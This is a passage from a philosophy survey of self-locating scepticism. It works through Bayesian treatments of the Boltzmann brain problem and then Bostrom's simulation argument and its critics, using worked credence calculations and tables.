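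In version 2, you take other suspicious possibilities seriously too. The pill may be another hallucinogen, someone may have stuck labels on bottles at random, or your eyes may be failing. Suppose there are 50 such hypotheses, including Labelscramble, each with a starting credence of 0.001. The ordinary hypothesis, that nothing strange is going on, gets the remaining 0.95. The chance of seeming to read those words is $10^{-4}$ on each suspicious hypothesis and $10^{-9}$ on the ordinary one. Your new credence in Labelscramble is

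$$\frac{0.001\times10^{-4}}{50\times0.001\times10^{-4}+0.95\times10^{-9}}\approx0.02.$$

The other 49 also rise to about 0.02 each, and together the 50 total about 0.9998. So you should be almost sure that something strange is going on, but still doubt that it is Labelscramble.

Version 3 is the same except that you know more about how the mistakes happen. Labelscramble makes people see a string of 100 random characters, which is nearly always gibberish, rather than a label chosen at random from those of 10,000 real drugs. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the chance of any particular string is about $10^{-143}$. A label that reads "Labelscramble" is now overwhelming evidence that you have *not* taken Labelscramble.

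| | Credence in Labelscramble, before and after | Credence that something strange is going on, after |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.001, then 1 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 0.001, then 0.02 | 0.9998 |
| Version 3 | 0.001, then about $10^{-141}$ | 0.9998 |

You can settle on any of these conclusions. In version 1 you have a reason to think you have taken the drug, even though you no longer trust your eyes. You were far more likely to have that visual impression if you had taken the drug than if you hadn't, and you can know this without being able to read labels reliably. The same impression is evidence both that your eyesight is unreliable and that it happens to have got this label right. This sounds odd because we usually learn that an instrument is faulty by checking it against another one.

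The other half of the puzzle depends on the false assumption that you must trust what you read if you don't believe you have taken Labelscramble. As Version 2 shows, you can doubt each suspicious explanation and still be nearly certain that one of them is true, in which case you don't trust the label.

### The same sums for Boltzmann brains

Let $E$ now be all your evidence, including what you seem to remember about cosmology. Elga calculates what you should believe with and without the indifference principle.

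If the principle is false, you may be confident that you are an ordinary person even supposing the universe is large. You can then accept the evidence from telescopes and conclude that you are an ordinary person in a universe with countless Boltzmann brains. This conclusion does not cast doubt on your memories.

If the principle is true, you can't conclude this, because in a large universe you would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain. The two main remaining hypotheses are that you are a person in a small universe and that you are a Boltzmann brain in a large one. Your exact experiences are unlikely on either hypothesis. A person might have had countless other lives, and it would be surprising for a small universe to look large through a telescope. But a random brain might have had any of those lives, or any jumble of colours and noises. Suppose the chance of your experiences is $10^{-40}$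 for a person in a small universe and $10^{-100}$ for a Boltzmann brain. If you initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely, you should then favour the small universe by $10^{60}$ to 1, as in version 3 of the pill case.

You would then be confident that you are not a Boltzmann brain. But you would think the cosmological evidence was misleading, so you would not go back to believing in the large universe.

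Elga next supposes that the cosmological evidence is absurdly strong, so that a person in a small universe would have had only, say, a $10^{-110}$ chance of your experiences. The hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain is now $10^{10}$ times as likely as the hypothesis that you are such a person. But other hypotheses that you could previously ignore now matter too. Perhaps everyone you have met is an actor and the science you have read is fake, or perhaps you are insane. Suppose the conspiracy starts out a million times less likely than the Boltzmann brain hypothesis but gives you a $10^{-80}$ chance of your experiences. It ends up $10^{14}$ times as likely as the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. As in version 2, you should think that something has gone badly wrong, without settling on Boltzmann brains as the explanation.

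You should conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain only if your experiences are vastly more likely on that hypothesis than on every rival one. Elga finds this assumption wildly implausible, but he says that even if it were true, the belief that you are a Boltzmann brain would be stable, as it is in version 1.

He seems to be right, with a qualification. In the pill case, you learned about drugs and bottles before you looked at the label, and the drug does not affect that knowledge. If you are a Boltzmann brain, anything you seem to have learned may be false. You would have to know how likely your experiences are on each hypothesis without relying on anything you remember, and Elga's model assumes that you can. Someone who believes she is a Boltzmann brain because cosmologists have discovered that there will be so many of them still faces the problem Carroll describes. Carroll's charge is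 a good objection to reaching the belief that way, but it does not show that nobody could reasonably hold it.

### How rare is an orderly experience?

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, had already argued that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject these cosmologies, although he agrees with Carroll that they are unstable. He supposes that there are $N_O$ possible orderly experiences, which people and Boltzmann brains can both have, and a much larger number $N_D$ of disorderly ones, which only Boltzmann brains can have. In a universe with only people, each orderly experience has a probability of $1/N_O$. When Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber people, the probability is spread almost evenly over all $N_O+N_D$ experiences. The orderly experience you are having now is therefore likelier in the first universe by a factor of about

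$$1+\frac{N_D}{N_O}.$$

With a thousand orderly experiences and a billion disorderly ones, having an orderly experience shifts the odds against the theory with Boltzmann brains by a factor of about a million. A cosmologist might initially consider that theory a thousand times more plausible than the other because it is simpler. After one orderly experience, she should favour the other theory by about a thousand to one.

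This argument assumes that you may treat your experience as a random draw from all the experiences in the universe. Carroll discusses an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki that makes this assumption look suspicious. Suppose biochemists estimate a 50 per cent chance that there is life in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if there is any, it includes a trillion intelligent beings. If you were a random draw from the intelligent beings in the solar system, you would almost certainly be a Jovian if there were any. Since you are human, you could conclude without looking that the chance of Jovians is below 1 per cent. Nobody should believe this, but Page rejects Boltzmann brains by the same reasoning, since disorderly brains, like Jovians, would make your own experience a smaller share of the total.

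Carroll prefers to treat you as a random draw from only those observers who have exactly your data. This rule gives you no reason to doubt that Jovians exist, since you already know you aren't one. It also gives you no reason to doubt that the universe is large merely because most of the brains in a large universe have disorderly experiences.

The answer depends heavily on how you should update your beliefs when you don't know who or where you are, and philosophers disagree about that. Maggiani compares three rules. Under *self-sampling*, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your universe. Under *compartmentalised conditionalisation*, you consider only whether at least one observer has your evidence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers who would have your evidence if it were true.

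To see the difference, suppose a small universe has ten billion observers, with a one in a billion chance that any of them has exactly your experiences. A large universe has $10^{50}$ observers, and $10^{20}$ of them are certain to have your experiences. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Rule | What it compares | Small universe | Large universe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Chance that a random observer has your experiences | $10^{-19}$ | $10^{-30}$ | Favours small by $10^{11}$ |
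| Compartmentalised conditionalisation | Chance that somebody has them | $10^{-9}$ | 1 | Favours large by $10^{9}$ |
| Self-indication | Expected number who have them | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{20}$ | Favours large by $10^{29}$ |

Page uses something like self-sampling, and Elga says in a note that he does too. On the other two rules, any experience is enormous evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains. Maggiani points out that even a medieval peasant looking at a cloud would have had this evidence, so modern cosmology would hardly matter. That is a good reason to distrust these rules, but self-sampling has problems too. It seems to imply that humanity will probably die out soon, since otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the people who will ever live. Bayes's rule alone is therefore not enough to dismiss Boltzmann brains, because the result depends on which of these other rules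 we combine it with.

### Can you exempt yourself?

Some philosophers accept the large universe and reject step 2. In *Does my total evidence support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?*, Dogramaci (2019) argues that this step ignores part of your evidence. Most birds can fly, but if you know that this bird is a penguin, you shouldn't conclude that it can. Similarly, most beings with your experiences may be Boltzmann brains, but you also know that you have a human body and live on a planet that is billions of years old. You learned both this and the idea of Boltzmann brains from the same science.

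This reply is not always reasonable. Suppose you are in a drug trial in which 90 per cent of the subjects will hallucinate an apple, and you seem to see an apple. You cannot argue that there is an apple in front of you and conclude that you are in the 10 per cent who don't hallucinate. Dogramaci thinks the cases differ because your knowledge of the trial doesn't depend on the apple, so you can give up the apple and keep the statistics. But if you give up ordinary science, you lose your reason for thinking that there are any Boltzmann brains. He agrees that the belief that you are a Boltzmann brain is unstable, but he uses the instability only to explain why you may keep your scientific evidence.

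Dogramaci accepts that Boltzmann brains with your experiences should reason in the same way. They will all rationally conclude that they are people, and they will all be wrong. This is uncomfortable but not contradictory. A more serious worry is that Dogramaci shows only that you cannot use science to argue that you are a Boltzmann brain and then reject the science, which doesn't establish that you may keep trusting it.

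Dogramaci and Schoenfield have a better argument, which compares "I am a Boltzmann brain" directly with "I am an ordinary observer". They assume that philosophers have already answered the traditional sceptic, so the odds of being a Boltzmann brain start very low. Your evidence could raise those odds only if a Boltzmann brain were more likely to have it than an ordinary observer. But an observer who is reliably in touch with her surroundings must have fairly coherent experiences, and a random brain need not. So your coherent experiences make it even less likely that you are a Boltzmann brain.

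The result is similar if your evidence is that there is an apple here and that it is raining now. Most Boltzmann brains are in empty space, with no apples or rain.

A sceptic may reply that she has in mind a Boltzmann brain whose experiences *are* coherent. Dogramaci and Schoenfield agree that this narrower hypothesis may become more likely. When you seem to see a cup of coffee, it becomes more likely that you are hallucinating coffee, since you have ruled out hallucinating a giraffe instead, but it doesn't become more likely that you are hallucinating at all.

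But cosmology makes it more likely that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains, and if it is, you are more likely to be one. Even so, cosmology need not make it more likely that you are one, because one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. Learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it cannot have landed on 3 or 4.

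So Dogramaci and Schoenfield would happily believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains if the physicists found good evidence for it. To do this they have to reject the indifference principle, and they offer an argument that it has absurd consequences. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that at least 99 per cent of those with exactly your evidence $E$ are Boltzmann brains. By the indifference principle, you should be more confident that you are a Boltzmann brain if $H$ is true than if it is false. It follows that $H$ is more likely if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are a person. But a Boltzmann brain's evidence is random, so it can't tell the brain anything about the universe, and $H$ was improbable to begin with. Therefore

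$$P(H\mid E,\text{person})<P(H\mid E,\text{brain})<\tfrac12.$$

This means that even if you assumed you were a person with reliable senses, you could never be confident of $H$, whatever you saw. If you examined thousands of brains that had the same evidence as you and found that every one was a Boltzmann brain, it would make no difference.

Pittard agrees that this would be absurd, but he rejects the second inequality. $H$ is about the beings who have *your* evidence, and it can be probable even if Boltzmann brains are rare. Suppose you seem to remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. A reliable person has about a $10^{-30}$ chance of seeing this. A random brain with a memory of 100 tosses is about as likely to "remember" 100 tails as any other number of tails, so its chance is roughly 1 in 100. Even if people outnumber orderly Boltzmann brains by nine to one, practically everyone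 with this memory is a Boltzmann brain. The contents of a random memory can therefore be relevant to $H$.

Evidence that would strongly support $H$ for a reliable person works in the same way. Pittard imagines a machine that examines 1,000 randomly chosen brains with orderly experiences and displays how many are Boltzmann brains. If Boltzmann brains are rare, hardly any reliable person will see it display 1,000, but a random brain may easily seem to see this. This answers the charge of absurdity, so the charge does not refute the indifference principle. Anyone who accepts the principle must be prepared to disbelieve cosmologists who say that Boltzmann brains will outnumber us.

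### Who has made the mistake?

Pittard thinks that this disbelief is where the real sceptical problem lies. He agrees that you should not think you are a Boltzmann brain. Suppose, however, that you have read many articles in which cosmologists agree that there will be a vast majority of Boltzmann brains among those with your experiences, and that the evidence seems as strong as the evidence that there is more than one galaxy. There are three possibilities:

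- The cosmologists' prediction is true.
- The cosmologists do agree on it, but it is false.
- It is false and they never agreed on it, so your impression that they did is badly mistaken.

If you accept the indifference principle, you can't both believe the prediction and trust your memory. If you have a false impression of what cosmologists say, you may be dreaming or the victim of an elaborate hoax, and you should doubt much else you believe. So you can keep your ordinary confidence only if you think the cosmologists are wrong. The stronger their evidence seems, the harder that is to believe, and at some point it may be more likely that you are dreaming than that they are wrong.

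He compares this to tossing 100 coins, picked up in different places, and seeing them all land tails. The chance that 100 fair coins all land the same way is $2^{-99}$, or about $10^{-30}$. Suppose your initial credence that you are in a very realistic dream or that someone is tampering with your mind is only one in a trillion, and that the chance of such a uniform result would then be one in a million. The product is $10^{-18}$, about a trillion times greater than $10^{-30}$. Pittard thinks the alternative explanation that a clever trickster has rigged the coins may be even more far-fetched than a dream.

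This is version 2 of Elga's pill case, as Pittard acknowledges, with a realistic story about how we might come to be in it. It also doesn't undermine itself in the obvious way, because a dream or a hoax could give you false information about cosmologists and leave your ability to reason intact. Even if your credence in deception starts low, evidence can raise it.

But Pittard concedes that the present evidence for Boltzmann brains is too weak to cause this problem. Maggiani also offers a reason why cosmologists could be wrong about them without being wrong about much else. He suggests that the standard model is an *effective theory*, one that works well within a certain range and fails outside it. For example, treating water as a continuous fluid gives excellent results until the lengths involved are as small as an atom. The standard model has done well for the roughly 14 billion years since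 the Big Bang, but predicting Boltzmann brains requires extending it to something like $10^{10^{66}}$ years.

Physicists have suggested several ways in which it might fail before then. Space could decay into a state with lower energy. Dark energy could grow stronger until it tore apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. It could also weaken, so that gravity pulled everything back together. Any of these would prevent the endless, nearly empty future in which Boltzmann brains could form. You can suspect that one of them will happen without thinking that the cosmologists are incompetent or that you are dreaming.

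This seems the most sensible response to the evidence we have. But as Maggiani admits, it would fail if we found and examined a large number of Boltzmann brains whose experiences matched ours, because their existence would no longer be a prediction about the remote future.

### Where the starting credences come from

Two works of 2026 suggest that counting Boltzmann brains is a distraction. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a reasoner with no *inductive bias*, meaning no tendency to expect some patterns rather than others, would have to conclude that she was probably a Boltzmann brain even if the universe contained none. If she thinks every possible sequence of experiences is equally likely, an orderly past gives her no reason to expect an orderly next minute, and most possible next minutes are chaotic. But someone who expects simple patterns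 to continue can regard herself as an ordinary observer even if she knows the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. The paper concludes that cosmologists should not judge a model by how many Boltzmann brains it contains.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a more radical version of this idea. Müller holds that you are a pattern of information that is not located anywhere in a physical world. A person and a Boltzmann brain may both represent the pattern, but he thinks it is a mistake to ask which one you are, like asking whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or your right. You can still ask what you will experience next. On Müller's theory, the most likely next experience is roughly the one that a short computer program could generate from your present state. "Business as usual" needs a shorter program than "suddenly everything falls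 apart", so you should expect it however many Boltzmann brains there are.

McQueen objects that the pattern must include more than your conscious experience, since otherwise the theory could not explain why you are likely to wake up from a dreamless sleep. But then a Boltzmann brain's pattern may also include the effects of empty space on the outer layers of the brain. If it does, its pattern differs from yours, and the theory has not shown that a Boltzmann brain should expect its experiences to continue as normal.

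We can reject Müller's theory and still agree that much depends on what we expect before we have any evidence. Maggiani makes a similar point. Each theory that predicts a majority of Boltzmann brains may be improbable, but there are many such theories, and together they could be fairly probable unless we start by giving all of them very little credence. He thinks defending that starting point is a task for the traditional opponents of scepticism, not for cosmologists.

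Calculations based on the coherence of your experience can't rule out every random-brain hypothesis, because a sceptic can always propose that you are a random brain with exactly the experiences you are having. On this hypothesis your experiences are certain, so Bayes's rule can never lower its odds against the hypothesis that you are a person. If you spread your starting credence evenly over everything a random brain might experience, the hypothesis that you are this particular brain gets almost none. But the sceptic can ask why you should spread it that way, and she could already ask the same question about the demon, who can also give you exactly these experiences.

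## Does the simulation argument undercut its own premises?

Like the argument about Boltzmann brains, the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation starts from ordinary science and concludes that many minds like ours are not where they seem to be, which may give us reason to doubt the science. But unlike a Boltzmann brain, which forms at random, a simulated mind could have learned about its world by observing it. It is therefore harder to show that someone who believes she is in a simulation has undermined her own evidence.

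### Three possibilities and one further step

Bostrom's 2003 argument is about "posthuman" civilisations, whose technology far exceeds ours. He estimates that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second (quoted in Thomas 2024, *Simulation Expectation*). A civilisation with many such computers could run an enormous number of *ancestor simulations*, each containing conscious people like its own forebears.

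Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, $f_I$ the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and $N_I$ the average number that each of these runs. If every simulation contains as many people as an original history, the fraction of people like us who are in simulations is

$$f_{sim}=\frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I+1}.$$

Suppose that only 1 per cent of civilisations become posthuman and only 1 per cent of those are interested, but that each interested one runs a million simulations. Then $f_P f_I N_I$ is 100, and 99 per cent of people like us are in simulations. Since $N_I$ is so large, the fraction can be low only if $f_P$ or $f_I$ is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these is true:

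1. Almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are in simulations.

Chalmers (2022), in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, gives a reason to question the formula. Posthumans might also fill other planets with flesh-and-blood people who live through human history again, and these people could outnumber the simulated ones.

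None of the three possibilities is the claim that *we* are in a simulation. To get there, Bostrom applies the indifference principle to everyone with experiences like ours. Let $S$ be "I am in a simulation" and call the three possibilities $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$. The principle makes $Cr(S\mid H_3)$ close to 1, so

$$Cr(S)\gtrsim 1-Cr(H_1\vee H_2).$$

Someone who is 70 per cent confident that the first or second possibility is true should therefore be at least about 30 per cent confident that she is in a simulation. She need not think it likely that she is. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives it a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a number. He remarks that people often accept the argument and find it obvious which of the three possibilities is true, but disagree about which.

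He also denies that this is a new version of the brain in a vat. Unlike the traditional sceptic, he starts by assuming that the world is much as we believe it to be, and argues that these beliefs give us a reason to take simulations seriously. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, thinks defenders of the argument often forget this. If they cannot explain why anyone would build so many deceptive worlds, and fall back on "who knows why they'd do it?", they are no longer arguing from what we believe about the world.

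### The simulators' computers

If we are in a simulation, all the computers we have ever studied are in it too. A piece in a chess program could carefully study how bishops move without learning anything about the silicon the program runs on. Chalmers quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who says that what matters is the computing power of the universe outside, "about which you know essentially nothing". Bostrom credits a version of this objection to a 2004 manuscript by Fabien Besnard, and *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) traces a similar one to Medvedev in 2003.

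If this objection succeeds, we could still be in a simulation, but we would have no good argument that we are. The objection also weakens some arguments against the simulation hypothesis. For example, a calculation might show that simulating our universe would take more energy than it contains. As *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) points out, the simulators' universe may have different physical laws, so this calculation would not rule out a simulation.

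Bostrom answers that we don't have to know whether our evidence is good, and takes the two cases in turn:

- If we are in a simulation, then the world outside permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third possibility is true.
- If we are not in a simulation, then our evidence about computers means what it seems to mean, and the original argument shows that one of the three possibilities is true.

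The second half of this is convincing if we can ignore demons and vats. The first half depends on how we state the third possibility. In the *FAQ*, Bostrom states it as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", which fits well enough even if I am the only person simulated. But in his 2003 argument, the third possibility is that almost *all* people like us are in simulations, and one simulation would not make that true. The simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate just me, and so might simulate hardly anyone else. Bostrom's argument therefore leaves four possibilities: the original three, and a fourth in which I am in a simulation but hardly anyone else is.

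### Good evidence about computers, poor evidence about hands

The best-developed version of the objection comes from Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*. He considers three claims:

- *Good Evidence*: we have scientific evidence about the physical limits of computation.
- *Impoverished Evidence*: none of my evidence bears on whether I am in a simulation, so I have no evidence that I possess two real human hands.
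- *Parity of Evidence*: I know at least as much about my own body as about the limits of computation.

Good Evidence, Impoverished Evidence and Parity of Evidence cannot all be true. Bostrom needs Good Evidence to show that posthumans could run so many simulations. He needs Impoverished Evidence for the indifference principle, because the proportion of people in simulations settles my credence that I am in one only if I know nothing else relevant. (If a gene always causes red hair and my hair is black, I should ignore how common the gene is when judging whether I have it.) Yet Parity of Evidence seems obviously true.

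Birch thinks we should reject Impoverished Evidence. If we do, we have good evidence about both computers and our hands. Bostrom's three possibilities remain, but nothing follows about how confident we should be that we are in a simulation.

Chalmers has an argument that could help Bostrom here. Suppose you know that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms, and you happen to be looking at a real one. Even if seeing a real zebra normally gives you excellent evidence that it is there, you should now be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram. Likewise, if you knew that most people like you were in simulations, you could no longer rely on your hands as evidence that you were not in one.

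This is right about zebras, but you presumably heard about the holograms from someone outside the zoo, whereas everything you know about simulations comes from the same world as your hands. Dogramaci made the same point about the drug trial and the apple. If the statistics make you doubt your hands, you need a reason not to doubt the statistics as well, which is the problem Birch raised.

He looks for such a reason on Bostrom's behalf. Perhaps a computer's limits do not depend on what it is made of, so we could discover them by studying simulated computers. But Bostrom himself says that computers made of nuclear matter or plasma might be much faster than ours, and the simulators may have different materials and different laws of physics.

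A better suggestion is that we know the minimum computing power available in the world outside. A real computer must be at least as powerful as any virtual computer it runs, so if our world contains powerful computers, the world outside must too. Chalmers argues similarly that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours. Birch replies that the simulators only have to make it *look* to one observer as if powerful virtual computers are possible, which takes far less computing power than building them.

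Elga's work on duplicates suggests another reason. Suppose the world contains one human being and one brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences. I can be unsure which of them I am and still be sure that bananas are yellow, because both live in the same world and have the same evidence about it. But if I learn that the brain sees bananas in a different colour, my doubt about which one I am makes me doubt the colour of bananas too. Simulated people could be wrong about bananas without undermining Bostrom's argument, provided that they were usually right about computers. Birch sees no reason to expect them to be right about computers, since posthumans might enjoy creating people whose apparent laws of physics are far more permissive than the real ones.

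Simulators might give simulated people a different physics from their own, but *ancestor* simulations give us some reason to expect otherwise. Someone recreating her own civilisation's past has to give the simulated people roughly the physics her ancestors had, or their telescopes and computers won't behave as her ancestors' did. If the third possibility is true because of simulations like these, most simulated people are well informed about computers. This reasoning doesn't apply to simulators designing a game.

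### If the evidence is bad, we may be in a simulation anyway

Bostrom could also give up Good Evidence and say only that our evidence is good *if* we are not in a simulation. Chalmers argues similarly that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation, since that is the most likely explanation. If the evidence isn't badly misleading, the original argument implies that we are probably in a simulation.

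The first step is doubtful. Nobody has built a computer with the mass of a planet, and physicists could be wrong about what one could do even if nobody is in a simulation. Chalmers accepts that simulations may turn out to need too much computing power. Birch adds that a demon or a vat could also make our evidence bad, and that someone who dismisses those possibilities needs to explain why she does not dismiss simulations too.

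Birch's main claim, however, is that even if we grant Bostrom his four possibilities, we get no minimum credence for being in a simulation. Defenders of Bostrom have answered that we do. If I am certain that one of the four is true, then

$$Cr(S)\geq 1-Cr(H_1\vee H_2)-Cr(H_3\wedge\neg S).$$

The last term is my credence that almost everyone like me is in a simulation but I am not. It must be tiny, by the indifference principle. If I am 70 per cent confident of the first or second possibility, and the last term is 0.01, my credence that I am in a simulation must be at least 0.29. This is nearly the number we had before, and I reached it without assuming that my evidence about computers was good.

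The mathematics is correct, so Birch has to question the indifference principle. He can do so with an example from his paper, in which carrying a certain gene corresponds to being in a simulation. Suppose someone tells me that 60 per cent of people carry the gene, but I also know that only people *without* it reliably hear the true figure. Should I still be at least 60 per cent confident that I carry it?

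Some invented numbers help. Suppose carriers hear a random whole number from 1 to 100, and that I initially considered each of those percentages equally likely to be the true one. If the true figure is 60 per cent, then a non-carrier is certain to hear "60" and a carrier has only a 1 in 100 chance of hearing it. So the probability that I am a carrier, given that the true figure is 60 per cent *and* that I heard it, is

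$$\frac{0.6\times0.01}{0.6\times0.01+0.4\times1}\approx0.015.$$

Having accurate information is strong evidence that I am not a carrier, but I don't know that my information is accurate. The probability that I am a carrier and hear "60" is $0.505\times0.01=0.00505$, where 0.505 is the average of the possible fractions. The probability that I am a non-carrier and hear "60" is $0.01\times0.4=0.004$. My credence that I carry the gene should therefore be about 0.56.

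Birch is right that the guarantee of 60 per cent fails, but in this example it fails by very little. It would fail badly if carriers almost never heard "60". The strength of Birch's objection therefore depends on how often people in simulations get evidence that vast numbers of simulations are possible. If most simulators copy their own history, people in simulations may get such evidence quite often. If simulators hide the possibility from the people they create, the fact that we have thought of it is evidence that we are not in a simulation.

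Bostrom could avoid this complication by counting only people who have evidence like ours. The indifference principle would then be much safer, but he would have to show that most of *those* people are in simulations, which requires knowing something about what simulators choose to reveal.

### How probable can our physics be?

Schwarz gives an argument that does not depend on how simulators behave. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that I am deceived, for example because I am a Boltzmann brain. Let Physics be everything we think we know about the physical world, including that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star. Schwarz says that Physics would be false if $D$ were true, so $P(\text{Physics}\mid D)=0$. He adds that if Physics implies there are many deceived minds like mine, the indifference principle makes $P(D\mid\text{Physics})$ high. He infers that $P(\text{Physics})$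 must be low.

The exact zero causes trouble. If Physics and $D$ cannot both be true, then $P(D\mid\text{Physics})$ is zero as well, or undefined if Physics has no probability at all, so it cannot be high. The argument works if we replace the zero with a small number. The probability that Physics and $D$ are both true is

$$P(\text{Physics})\,P(D\mid\text{Physics})=P(D)\,P(\text{Physics}\mid D)\leq P(\text{Physics}\mid D).$$

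Suppose that $P(\text{Physics}\mid D)=0.001$ and $P(D\mid\text{Physics})=0.9$. Then

$$P(\text{Physics})\leq\frac{0.001}{0.9}\approx0.0011.$$

I should therefore be almost 99.9 per cent confident that some of what I think I know about the physical world is false. The result is even stranger if $D$ has a prior probability of 0.5. $P(\text{Physics})$ is then about 0.00056, and only a tenth of that comes from cases where I am not deceived. This makes $P(\text{Physics}\mid\neg D)$ about 0.0001, so I would have to reject our physics even if I assumed that nothing is deceiving me.

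Schwarz concludes that we must give up either the indifference principle or our trust in empirical methods, and he gives up the principle. He points out that everything we have observed is compatible with the hypothesis that the whole world will turn into plum jam tomorrow, or that I am really Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating a café. We give such hypotheses almost no credence, and we could learn nothing from experience if we didn't. Some deceived people, such as Boltzmann brains, may live in the same universe as people who are not deceived, but Schwarz sees no reason to give the hypothesis that I am one of them more credence than the hypothesis about jam. So even if I know how many deceived people there are, I need not divide my credence equally among them and the people who are not deceived.

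Schwarz admits that this begs the question against anyone who thinks we are in a simulation, but he doesn't think we need to argue from premises a sceptic would accept. His position conflicts with Builes's argument that two hypotheses must be equally simple if they describe the same universe and differ only about who I am in it. He would have to say that something besides simplicity can make a hypothesis initially more probable.

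For simulations, how strong the bound is depends on what we include in Physics. If Physics includes the claim that no hidden computer is running our world, then it is false if we are in a simulation. But the simulation argument needs only claims about what computers can do, and these could easily be true in an ancestor simulation. If the probability that they are true, given that I am in a simulation, is 0.5, the bound is $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$, which is no threat to science.

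Someone can also avoid the problem by giving up less than either of the responses Schwarz describes would require. They can keep the indifference principle and nearly all of physics, and reject only the prediction that there will be huge numbers of simulations. That prediction fails in exactly the first two of Bostrom's possibilities. Elga's believer in a small universe responds similarly, but she has to reject what her telescopes seem to show, whereas we have no comparable evidence about what posthumans will want to do.

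### Comparing whole worlds

Schwarz also notices something odd about the simplest version of the argument. Its premise is that there will be simulated people in the future, and its conclusion is that I am probably one of them, even though I know that I am not in the future.

Some defenders of the argument therefore compare the history that science describes with other histories, instead of asking which person I am within it. Suppose there is one original twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, all slightly different, and that exactly one of the ten contains a kitchen like mine, with the same crack in the ceiling. In the history I ordinarily believe in, my kitchen is in the original century, and the later simulations fail to reproduce the crack. Nobody in those simulations has my evidence, so the indifference principle does not apply.

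But there are nine other possible histories with the same structure, in which the kitchen is in one of the *simulated* centuries. Before anyone had looked at a ceiling, there was no apparent reason to think any of the ten more likely than the others. Seeing the crack doesn't change this, since all ten histories contain it. So if I give the first history a credence of 5 per cent, I should give the other nine 45 per cent between them.

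This answers the charge of selective scepticism, that I believe what science says about computers but disbelieve what it says about my hands. I now treat the scientific picture as one of several hypotheses that predict the same experiences, and compare their starting credences.

The drawback is that nearly everything now depends on those starting credences, and it is not always clear which histories have the same structure. In a standard puzzle that shows the problem, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Half of the cubes have sides shorter than six inches if every length is equally likely, but only a quarter do if every face area is equally likely.

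The method can also make evidence about computers irrelevant. Suppose all our science indicates that simulations are impossible. There could still be a world with different physics that contains a trillion simulations of people with exactly this science. Unless such a world starts out about a trillion times less likely than ours, we might have to conclude that we are in it. One can avoid this by comparing only histories with equal numbers of people, but then the method can't assess many of the hypotheses that matter. *On whether we're living in a simulation* says that the original argument only "looked down", from a universe like ours into the simulations it might contain. It should also have looked up, which requires starting credences about where we are in a possible chain of simulations within simulations.

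### Evidence used only on one side

Thomas tries to keep the evidence about computers and avoid the charge that the argument undermines itself. He agrees that we have little reason to believe Bostrom's third possibility, because if we are in a simulation we know very little about the world outside. So he uses our scientific evidence only on the supposition that we are *not* in a simulation, since we could then take it at face value.

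In his example, if we are not in a simulation, there is a 90 per cent chance that no simulated people like us will ever exist, and a 10 per cent chance that there will be 100 for every unsimulated one. The average, or *expected*, ratio is

$$0.9\times0+0.1\times100=10.$$

Thomas proves that the odds that I am in a simulation are then at least 10 to 1, if I have no other relevant evidence. I am nine times as likely to be an unsimulated person in a world without simulations as to be an unsimulated person in a world with many. By the indifference principle, I am 100 times as likely to be a simulated person in a world with many as to be an unsimulated person in such a world. The three probabilities are therefore in the proportion 9 : 1 : 100, which gives odds of 100 to 10 that I am simulated.

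Thomas's conclusion is much stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom allows someone who doubts that there will be many simulations to doubt that she is in one. On Thomas's argument, if she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of many simulations given that we are unsimulated, she should be at least 91 per cent confident that we are simulated.

The weak point seems to be the 10 per cent. Before I hear of the argument, I may take it for granted that I am unsimulated and be 90 per cent confident that there will be no simulations. Once I accept the indifference principle, I can't keep both my overall credence that there will be no simulations and my credence in this on the supposition that I am unsimulated. I could keep the overall credence and change the other. The table compares the two ways of adjusting.

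| Hypothesis | Thomas's adjustment | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations, and I am unsimulated | 0.082 | 0.900 |
| Many simulations, and I am unsimulated | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Many simulations, and I am simulated | 0.909 | 0.099 |

Both columns obey the indifference principle. In the second, I must be about 99.9 per cent confident, *supposing* that we are unsimulated, that our descendants will run no simulations. That is odd, because on that supposition my evidence is good, and it supported only 90 per cent confidence. In the first column, I become 92 per cent confident that there are many simulations just by reflecting that there might be. The self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more people like me, leads to the same conclusion, though Thomas does not assume it. If that assumption seems suspect for Boltzmann brains, the first column should seem suspect too.

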